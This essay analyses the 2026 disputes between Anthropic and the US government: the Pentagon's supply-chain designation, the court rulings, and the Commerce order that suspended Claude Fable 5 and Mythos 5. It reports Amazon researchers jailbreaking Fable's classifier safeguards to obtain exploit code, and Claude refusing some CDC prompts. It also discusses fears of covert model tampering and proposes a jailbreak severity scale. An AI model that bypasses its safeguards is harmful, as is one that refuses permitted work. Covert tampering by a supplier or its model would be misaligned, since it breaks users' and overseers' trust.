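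The FAA also chose how to use the people it had. In February 2017, three unions representing its staff complained that the agency's Boeing office focused on meeting the company's certification needs and put few resources into oversight. They said a planned reorganisation would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%. If the FAA had only been overstretched, it would have wanted to keep those engineers on the riskiest items.

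The FAA had also been lenient with sanctions. In 2015 Boeing paid $12 million to settle a series of enforcement cases, and agreed that the two people in charge of its delegated staff would not advocate for the company. Boeing faced up to $24 million in further penalties if it broke the agreement. By 2019 it had missed some of its obligations, according to the *Washington Post*, and the FAA had not imposed the extra penalty, even though it needed no engineers to do so.

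Understaffing therefore explains much of why the FAA delegated so much certification work to Boeing and did not check it well. It does not explain why FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own experts, or why Boeing's representatives could lawfully keep quiet.

### A failure without a spiral

In the MAX case, anyone who had read the 2013 minutes knew why Boeing wanted to present MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim. The FAA saw only that description, which could have been an ordinary engineering judgement.

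The FAA accepted the most charitable reading of Boeing's conduct without checking it, rather than acting on the worst one. Even after the second crash, it did not ground the MAX until China, the European Union, Canada and others had done so. The FAA also treats pilots charitably, but it sets conditions for them and loses little information as a result of its charity.

Before the crashes, distrust grew inside the FAA, but Boeing and the FAA did not make each other more suspicious, so this was not a hostile attribution spiral. Specialists who saw their managers side with Boeing concluded that objections were pointless, and some stopped raising them. Managers who heard fewer objections would have had less reason to doubt that the system worked.

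The unions' suspicion proved correct. A month before the FAA certified the MAX, they warned that a company under financial pressure would not always judge its own designs properly, which could put many unsafe aircraft into service. They pointed to how Boeing's delegated staff had already performed, so their distrust was already warranted at the time. The motives of the FAA's managers are less certain. They may have wanted to please Boeing, or they may have believed that the company had earned their confidence after a decade with one passenger death on American airlines.

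## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a contract dispute that became a security designation

The FAA knew too little about the 737 MAX because it relied on Boeing to tell it what mattered. The Pentagon knew much more about Anthropic's AI model, Claude. It had used Claude since 2024 and tested each version before deploying it, and one of its security agencies had vetted the company for 18 months. The Pentagon still declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, a label that shuts a company's products out of sensitive defence systems. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of the powers involved.

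### A customer with the powers of a state

The Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, was Anthropic's customer, not its safety regulator. Unlike a regulator, which has to justify penalising a company it distrusts, a customer can switch suppliers for a poor reason or for none. Nobody disputed that the department could stop using Claude.

The Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but it could also keep other companies from using Claude in their defence work and threaten to force Anthropic to supply it. The law requires grounds for these last two measures. Whether the Pentagon's suspicion was warranted therefore matters much more to its decision to designate Anthropic than to its decision to stop buying Claude.

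Nuclear companies had complained that the NRC demanded too much caution, but in this dispute the roles were reversed. Anthropic wanted limits on how the government could use its product, and the government objected. The two sides were also bargaining, so either might have made threats out of real fear or to get better terms.

### From a $200 million agreement to a deadline

The fullest account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August 2026. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see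 how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce these limits.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, and the department asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

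Both sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in February he discussed the subject with the *New York Times*. Newspapers quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Michael and Amodei both mentioned the "noise" in the press.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, attended, and the government did not dispute her account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply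 Claude without restrictions.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the department and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced its own deal to supply AI to the Pentagon.

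The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo on the risk that Michael wrote, dated Monday 2 March. The next day, Hegseth made two designations under two different laws. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice that it was a supply-chain risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of their contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the department's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

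### How the department read Anthropic

In his memo, Michael wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He accused the company of using the talks for publicity and of acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also wrote that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. He concluded that the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that the company might disable or alter Claude during combat.

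Michael later explained that "approval role" referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025, where Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, since it allowed for exceptions, but an officer who imagined making that call during an attack would probably hear it as a demand for a veto.

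According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had reportedly raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the 3 January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation. The court record does not show whether the executive who raised the concerns was worried about the law, morality or Claude's competence.

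A more modest version of the department's fear does not depend on any of this. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty for the military if it reserves control over lawful uses. An incident in 2025 gives this some support. The ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked to fix the problem, and there is no sign that the agency suspected malice, but the supplier's well-meant restrictions had interfered with government work.

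### How Anthropic read the department

Anthropic's early objections did not depend on the department's motives. Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He wrote that the company was not "second-guessing" the department's expertise, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

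Department spokesman Sean Parnell denied any interest in mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If he was right, the two sides disagreed less about how the military would use Claude than about who should have the power to prohibit those uses.

The announcements of 27 February gave Anthropic much better grounds for suspecting hostility. Trump called it a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal", and wrote that its true objective was to "seize veto power" over military operations. That day Amodei wrote a memo to his staff, which *The Information* published on 4 March. He called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the department were saying "just straight up lies". He thought the department disfavoured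 Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had held to its limits. Anthropic sued on 9 March, alleging that the security designation was a pretext for punishing it.

### Two laws with different definitions

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sole authority to review decisions under one of the two laws. Lin handled the other designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders of 27 February, and suspended all three on 26 March. According to the Associated Press (2026), she wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command.

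On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". MeriTalk reported that defence contractors therefore still could not use Claude on their military contracts.

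Lin then held in August that the designation before her was unlawful. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

| | Lin's case | The D.C. Circuit's case |
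|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from the 2011 defence authorisation act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Manipulate a product so as to deny its function, with or without malice (as the majority read it) |
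| Ruling | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2-1 |

Lin thought Congress had written the statute in her case to stop covert acts such as hidden malicious code. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and put them in a contract, and she saw no reason to infer from this that it would secretly tamper with Claude. By the time she ruled, the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the government's case depended on distrust of Anthropic.

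Bot Mutiny quotes both D.C. Circuit opinions on the broader law. Katsas had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour "with noble intentions", but he thought the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Henderson replied that the verbs around "manipulate" in the 2018 law, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", limit the definition to deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that if the company that replaced Anthropic refused the department's terms, the department could threaten it with the same label.

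Congress's choice of "any person" supports Katsas, but the neighbouring verbs support Henderson. Another reason to hesitate over the majority's reading is that every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so if that counts as manipulation, nearly any supplier could meet the definition. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different meaning.

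#### What can Anthropic do to Claude?

The courts also drew different conclusions from how Anthropic delivers its models. Once a version of Claude is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the department tests before deciding whether to install it. Lin concluded that Michael's fear of interference during a battle was baseless, and that a future version presented no emergency because the department could decline to install it.

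Katsas wrote for the majority that the department needs new versions to keep up and cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". Anthropic trains each of those versions. This rebuts the claim that Anthropic has no way to affect the department's future systems, but not Lin's point about testing. If a new version refused ordinary military tasks, tests that imitate those tasks should reveal it. Tests are less likely to catch a version that misbehaves only in some rare situation, so the department might reasonably consider a supplier's character as well as its test results. In the case before Lin, however, the department offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate.

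#### What a refusal is evidence of

An invented example can show how much depends on the definition. Suppose an official thinks 80% of AI suppliers don't mind how the military uses their models, 19% object to some uses and will say so, and 1% would secretly tamper with a model. Objectors nearly always refuse an "any lawful use" term. Secret saboteurs refuse less often, because signing would keep them inside the department's systems. The official can then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a supplier who refuses is of each type.

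| Type of supplier | Before the refusal | Chance of refusing | After the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not mind | 80% | 5% | 18.7% |
| Objects openly | 19% | 90% | 79.9% |
| Would secretly tamper | 1% | 30% | 1.4% |

The refusal makes it about four times as likely that the company is an open objector, but hardly changes the chance that it is a saboteur. Under the law that Lin applied, only a saboteur is a supply-chain risk. On the majority's reading of the 2018 law, an objector can also be a supply-chain risk, because it may train its objections into the next version. Two judges could therefore agree on every number in the table and still rule differently. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute she applied.

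### Deference and motive

Differences in the statutes cannot fully explain why the courts ruled differently, because both also had to decide whether the government had violated the Constitution. Lin found that the department should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. The department had relied on "a core misunderstanding" of the technology that Anthropic "could have readily dispelled". The majority held that the need to act quickly justified giving notice afterwards. It also considered any breach of the statute's notice rules harmless, because the department sent its evidence on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth declined on 3 June to change his mind.

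That later refusal is weak evidence that an earlier explanation would have made no difference. Hegseth had publicly called his decision final on 27 February, so reversing it in June would have been harder for him than asking a question in February.

The courts also differed over how far to defer to the department on alternatives to exclusion. The law in Lin's case requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to explain this to Congress. Lin found only boilerplate. The department's own rules also called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. The majority allowed Hegseth to make "a clean break" without examining every use of Claude by every contractor. Katsas and Rao had already questioned at the hearing in May whether judges could second-guess the secretary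 about an unpredictable technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The courts disagreed most sharply about motive. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The majority held that the department excluded the company for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for supporting AI regulation. This is partly because they judged different acts. Lin considered the designation together with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic, and focused mainly on the company's public criticism of the department's demands. But both designations date from the same day and rest largely on Michael's memo, so the courts also drew different inferences from much the same evidence.

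Some of Lin's evidence is weaker than it looks. She noted that the sanctions came a day after Amodei's public refusal, but they also came on a deadline Hegseth had set three days earlier. She also saw a contradiction in his threat to use the Defense Production Act, since a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it. But the military has the most reason to worry about restrictions imposed by a supplier it depends on. The threat is harder to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because it makes little sense to force a suspected saboteur to supply your software.

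Other evidence is stronger. Michael's memo lists press statements among the reasons that the risk had increased. The orders of 27 February reached far beyond military systems, to agencies such as the Treasury and to contractors' private business. The government later conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on that business. The government's explanation also changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from updates.

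The government also told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of its contract terms. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the danger, which is hard to reconcile with the majority's finding that the department excluded Anthropic because it refused to sign. The department could answer that willingness to sign would have shown good faith, but then the designation would be a judgement about the company's attitude, as Lin had said it was.

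### Where the litigation stands

Lin's August judgment did not affect the designation under the 2018 law, and on 3 September the department said that the designation stood. The D.C. Circuit agreed, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought that the full court would probably rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Neither lawsuit concerns the June order against Anthropic's models, which the Commerce Department issued under export-control law.

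### The four questions, from the department's side

Anthropic's refusal to drop its two limits was clear, because it stated them and gave its reasons, but its offer to grant exceptions by phone and its question to Palantir were ambiguous. Either could have come from a company that wanted control over military operations, or from one trying to make its limits workable and understand how its product was used.

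The department acted on the worst reading before checking it properly. It had talked to Anthropic for months and knew the company's position on the contract. But nothing in Lin's order indicates that the department asked Anthropic whether it could interfere with a running model before accusing it of having that ability, and Amodei had already answered the question about the operation. The time for a real check was before 27 February, because Michael wrote his assessment after Hegseth had announced the result.

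The department then used Anthropic's reaction as further evidence against it. Michael's declaration of 17 March cited an angry memo from Amodei to his staff. Amodei had written the memo after the government cut the company off, and nobody outside Anthropic seems to have known about it until after the designation. This is close to the mistake in the example of the three withheld documents. An honest company might well accuse the department of lying a few hours after being publicly called a traitor, so the memo is weak evidence about whether Anthropic was trustworthy before then.

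Later evidence has not supported the fear of sabotage. The department was auditing its systems for malicious changes, and the government did not report finding any to Lin. By April, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, and Anthropic was discussing further cooperation with the White House. The more modest fear, that Anthropic would insist on limits the department did not want, was correct from the start.

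### The four questions, from Anthropic's side

The demand for "any lawful use" had an innocent explanation, since a military that buys from several AI companies has good reason to want the same terms from all of them. Hegseth's January directive also did not single out Anthropic. The threat to designate the company was less ambiguous but might still have been a negotiating tactic. The statements of 27 February are harder to interpret innocently.

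Anthropic did not at first act on the most hostile interpretation of the department's motives. It exchanged drafts for almost three months, gave up most of its restrictions and offered to leave on good terms. Officials could fairly object that Amodei was campaigning publicly on the same subject during private talks, though he had held those views for years and both sides' positions were reaching the press. His memo of 27 February attributed political motives to the department, but by then the president had called Anthropic's employees "Leftwing nut jobs".

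Each step of the government's response, from the deadline to the ban on doing business with defence contractors, gave Anthropic new grounds for suspicion. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company, worried about the designation, and it estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Anthropic sued, but almost any company in its place would have done the same, so such a lawsuit is weak evidence that a company is hostile to the government.

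Courts have supported the suspicion of retaliation for some acts but not all. Lin found retaliation in all three acts before her. The D.C. Circuit found none in the exclusion under the 2018 law, though its full court may reconsider. A separate suspicion, that the department wanted to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, remains unproven. Amodei's argument did not depend on it, because he objected to leaving those uses open regardless of what current officials intended.

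### Conflict, retaliation and a short spiral

Until 24 February, the dispute was mainly a conflict of interests. The department did not want a supplier to decide which lawful missions its software could support, and Anthropic wanted to decide that for two kinds of mission. Each understood the other's position fairly well. As in Jervis's example of the United States and Japan in the 1930s, clearing up misunderstandings would not have removed the disagreement, although Michael's email of 4 March suggests that better wording might have settled it.

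Retaliation best explains the orders of 27 February. Fear for military systems cannot explain why the orders were so broad, and Michael kept negotiating as if he did not believe Anthropic was dangerous. It is less clear that the designation under the 2018 law was retaliation, because it was narrower and the department had a real reason to avoid a supplier whose limits it rejected.

A hostile attribution spiral played a smaller part. Each side's public statements made the other more defensive. The department misunderstood what Anthropic could do to a running model, and later treated the company's anger as proof of hostility. But the spiral did not affect every part of the relationship. In April, while both lawsuits were under way, Anthropic briefed officials at several agencies on Mythos before making it available outside the company.

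The department may have made it harder to learn about its other suppliers' doubts. It treated Anthropic's announcement of its reservations as grounds for suspicion, so a company with the same doubts about its own model now has a reason to sign the contract and not mention them. Trade associations told Lin that government contractors feared similar treatment, and 38 people who work in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

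## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models and the secret testing rules that followed

On 12 June 2026, three months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using the company's two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down worldwide. The Pentagon had objected to the limits Anthropic placed on Claude, but other officials were now complaining that the limits on Fable were too easy to get around.

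### From launch to shutdown in three days

In April Anthropic had announced the first Mythos model, which was so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked, but the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pressing for export controls before Fable came out.

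Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations, while Fable 5 went to the public with stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable that week, found a way around some of its safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading company's models.

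Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. the next day. It required a licence for any use of either model by a foreign person, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* points out that the letter cited the risk of use by foreign military intelligence and threatened criminal penalties, but mentioned neither Amazon's report nor cybersecurity. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

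Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day.

### What each side says happened

Officials and people close to Anthropic disagree about almost every step. The table below draws on Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which all rely mostly on unnamed sources.

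| | Government side | Anthropic side |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | Officials said this release would be the first test of a new executive order | The government knew the launch date and explicitly approved the release |
| First contact on 12 June | Officials spent hours that morning asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable | The government called at 1 p.m., set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details |
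| Reaching Amodei | Anthropic said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |
| The flaw | It gave access to Mythos's cyber abilities, and Anthropic brushed it off | It was narrow, and Anthropic never refused to fix it |

The fullest on-record account from the government's side came from David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former AI czar. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, Sacks wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Amodei declined, and that the government then acted "reluctantly". Sacks said he believed this after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is at least partly second-hand.

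Both sides could be telling the truth about the refusal. Anthropic later trained a classifier to block the technique, but it could hardly have done so in 90 minutes. That afternoon it could only withdraw Fable or leave it running while it worked on the problem. An official who wanted it withdrawn would see leaving it running as a refusal to act, while Anthropic could honestly think it had refused only to withdraw a product.

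Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order, which Trump signed on 2 June. But Fable came out just a week later, and the rules the order called for were not due until August. Anthropic had less excuse if officials had told it privately what they expected, as Fox Business's sources say. Otherwise, officials were accusing it of breaking an unwritten standard.

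### How serious was the bypass?

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which Fable's testers had used to find a few minor flaws that were already known. It said other companies' public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard for a recall to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It called the order "a misunderstanding".

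Later tests mostly supported Anthropic. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also said that the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

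But Anthropic ran these tests itself and was also the source for CAISI's opinion. Katie Moussouris, a security executive, told Axios that the government's reaction was "way out of line" with Amazon's findings, but she had received the report from Anthropic. She was still better placed to judge than most commentators, who had not read it.

Anthropic's first statement also left out the exploit code. The company's own guidelines for Fable treat writing exploits as high-risk work that the classifiers should block, so Amazon had found a real gap in the safeguards, even if the result gave an attacker nothing new. "Misunderstanding" fairly describes the government's view of the bypass's danger, but it understates what Amazon found.

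The government's best argument depended less on this particular bypass. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the first report of Lutnick's letter, that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. By this argument, any hole in the safeguards suggested there might be others, and the danger was greatest while officials were still securing their networks. The dates are consistent with this, since the executive order told agencies to prioritise this work by 2 July and the controls ended on 30 June. But the same argument would have justified asking for a delay before the launch, which the government knew about in advance.

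Semafor reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House also feared a Chinese-linked group had obtained access to Mythos. Semafor could not establish how the group got in or how officials learned of it. Anthropic said the government had not mentioned Chinese access during the talks about Fable, so if this fear was a reason for the order, the company had no chance to respond to it.

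### Leverage, or caution by the wrong people?

Some critics thought the government wanted power over Anthropic or over other countries. The order came three days before Trump arrived at the G7 summit in France, and Gizmodo suggested that control over American models could give him leverage with allies. Trump had refused a British request for an exemption. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former adviser in his administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic" or extreme national-security caution. Sacks denied any connection with Anthropic's earlier disputes.

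The order's legal basis was weak. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, doubted that the letter even covered access through a chatbot. Officials might have used an ill-fitting law because they wanted to punish the company, or because they were frightened and had one evening to act and no law written for the purpose.

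One official told Axios that everybody had called Anthropic "a bad actor", that some had wanted to give it a chance, and that "they screwed us". A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a better attitude at Anthropic might resolve matters if perfect safeguards proved impossible, though this would not have repaired the safeguards. Officials have reason to distrust a company that dismisses a warning, since it may dismiss the next one. But an official who already expects bad faith can also easily mistake a technical disagreement for contempt.

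### A partial test: OpenAI's GPT-5.6

In late June the White House asked OpenAI, which had better relations with the administration, to restrict its next model too. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch. OpenAI complied and released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June. But it wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", as Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* reported. The government approved a general release on 8 July.

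The request to OpenAI counts against the claim that the government had simply singled out Anthropic. Officials who only wanted to harm the company had little reason to delay its main rival's product. The day after the shutdown, an official had already told Axios that any future model at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, and a source later said the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who called the new approval process "maximally terrible", took the request as a sign that crippling Anthropic was not the main aim (*White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*).

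But officials treated the two companies differently. OpenAI received a request before its launch and could serve some customers throughout. After its own launch, Anthropic received an order backed by the threat of prosecution, and for two weeks no customer could use either of its models. Part of this difference has an innocent explanation, because Fable was already public and Anthropic had apparently refused a request to withdraw it. OpenAI also complied knowing what had just happened to Anthropic, so nobody knows how officials would have responded if it had refused.

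The comparison also doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 stayed on the market. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* had described that older OpenAI model as matching Mythos's capabilities, and Anthropic found that it could identify the same flaws as Fable did in Amazon's report. Officials said they did not think any other available model was as capable as Mythos. They may have been right, but they published no measurements. By late June they also had a reason to look consistent, since critics were already accusing them of targeting one company. The simplest explanation is that officials were really worried about models of this kind and were also harsher with a company they distrusted.

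### What Anthropic agreed to do

Anthropic repaired the relationship mainly by giving the government more to check. Its new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also interrupted more harmless programming work. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to future models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with help from its staff. It also promised to report significant bypasses quickly, set aside computing power for government research and help draft an industry-wide standard.

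Some of this was ordinary reassurance. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and had long argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process. Early access also gives officials information they would otherwise have to take on trust. The FAA lacked that kind of information about the 737 MAX.

Other parts look more like submission. Anthropic still maintained that Amazon's technique had exposed only routine defensive work, but it blocked the technique anyway and made Fable less useful to its customers. It had strong reasons to settle. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its products. Officials also reportedly preferred dealing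 with Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown, who had replaced Amodei in the talks. Lutnick said the two weeks had gone into ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, which could cover much more than resistance to bypasses.

A threat can accompany a useful reform, as in the enforcement pyramid, but there the firm knows the steps in advance and can return to lighter penalties by complying. Anthropic's published list contains only its own commitments, with no promise from the government to give notice, share its evidence or hear an appeal before next withdrawing a model. The list therefore did much more to reassure officials than to reassure the company.

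### A shared scale for bypasses

On 12 June officials and Anthropic were arguing over the word "serious" without an agreed meaning for it. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A bypass that gets a model to do forbidden things is commonly called a jailbreak, and the draft, which Anthropic published after Fable's return, rates the severity of cyber jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is several times as serious as the one below it. The rating combines answers to four questions:

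- How far does the technique take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- How many kinds of target or attack does it work on?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find out about it?

If the answer to the first question is "no further at all", the rating is 0 and the scoring stops. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw from 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, before any other tool could, the rating would have been high. The same behaviour would score 0 today because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

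The scale would have made much of the dispute over Fable testable. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique was fairly simple, so it might have scored high for ease of use. But if Haiku 4.5 could produce the same results, the technique gave an attacker nothing new, and the rating would be 0. If the technique opened up Mythos's full abilities, as officials believed, it would score high on both of the first two questions. A neutral tester with Amazon's report and a few older models could have found out which description was right without either side having to judge the other's motives first.

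The draft would leave some ambiguity, because people still have to score each answer and may raise the final rating at their discretion, though never lower it. The draft also does not bind the government, and a rating of 3 does not by itself determine whether to warn users, restrict access or recall a model.

Another weakness of the scale is that it compares each jailbreak with existing tools. If every new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each jailbreak may add little to what attackers can already do, even as the total danger grows. The NRC had a related problem at Davis-Besse, where its colour ratings stayed green while small signs of trouble accumulated. A scale for single jailbreaks therefore needs a separate limit on total risk. Officials were trying to decide on that limit when they talked about securing their networks first.

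### The order that disclaimed licensing

The executive order of 2 June, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary testing framework. A developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The NSA's director would decide which models were covered, using classified tests of their cyber abilities.

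The order stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing. Ten days later, Lutnick required licences for Fable and Mythos, but he did so under export-control law, so the requirement did not strictly contradict the order. In practice, companies learned that declining a voluntary request could lead to a compulsory order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* therefore calls the framework voluntary in name only, but concedes that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate.

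Officials finished the framework on time and went over it with companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It does not apply to developers who let anyone download their models.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the rules under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The group wanted to know which companies took part and what legal authority the framework had (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the government handed over 132 pages, which Marcus thought revealed very little (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides then agreed on a narrower request.

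On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in response. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the official list. One record is the seven-page framework, and another is a draft executive order from May, which the government cited as the document on its legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies about which partners could use a model before its release. The earliest message dates from 25 June, so officials were approving individual customers more than a month before they finished the rules for doing so.

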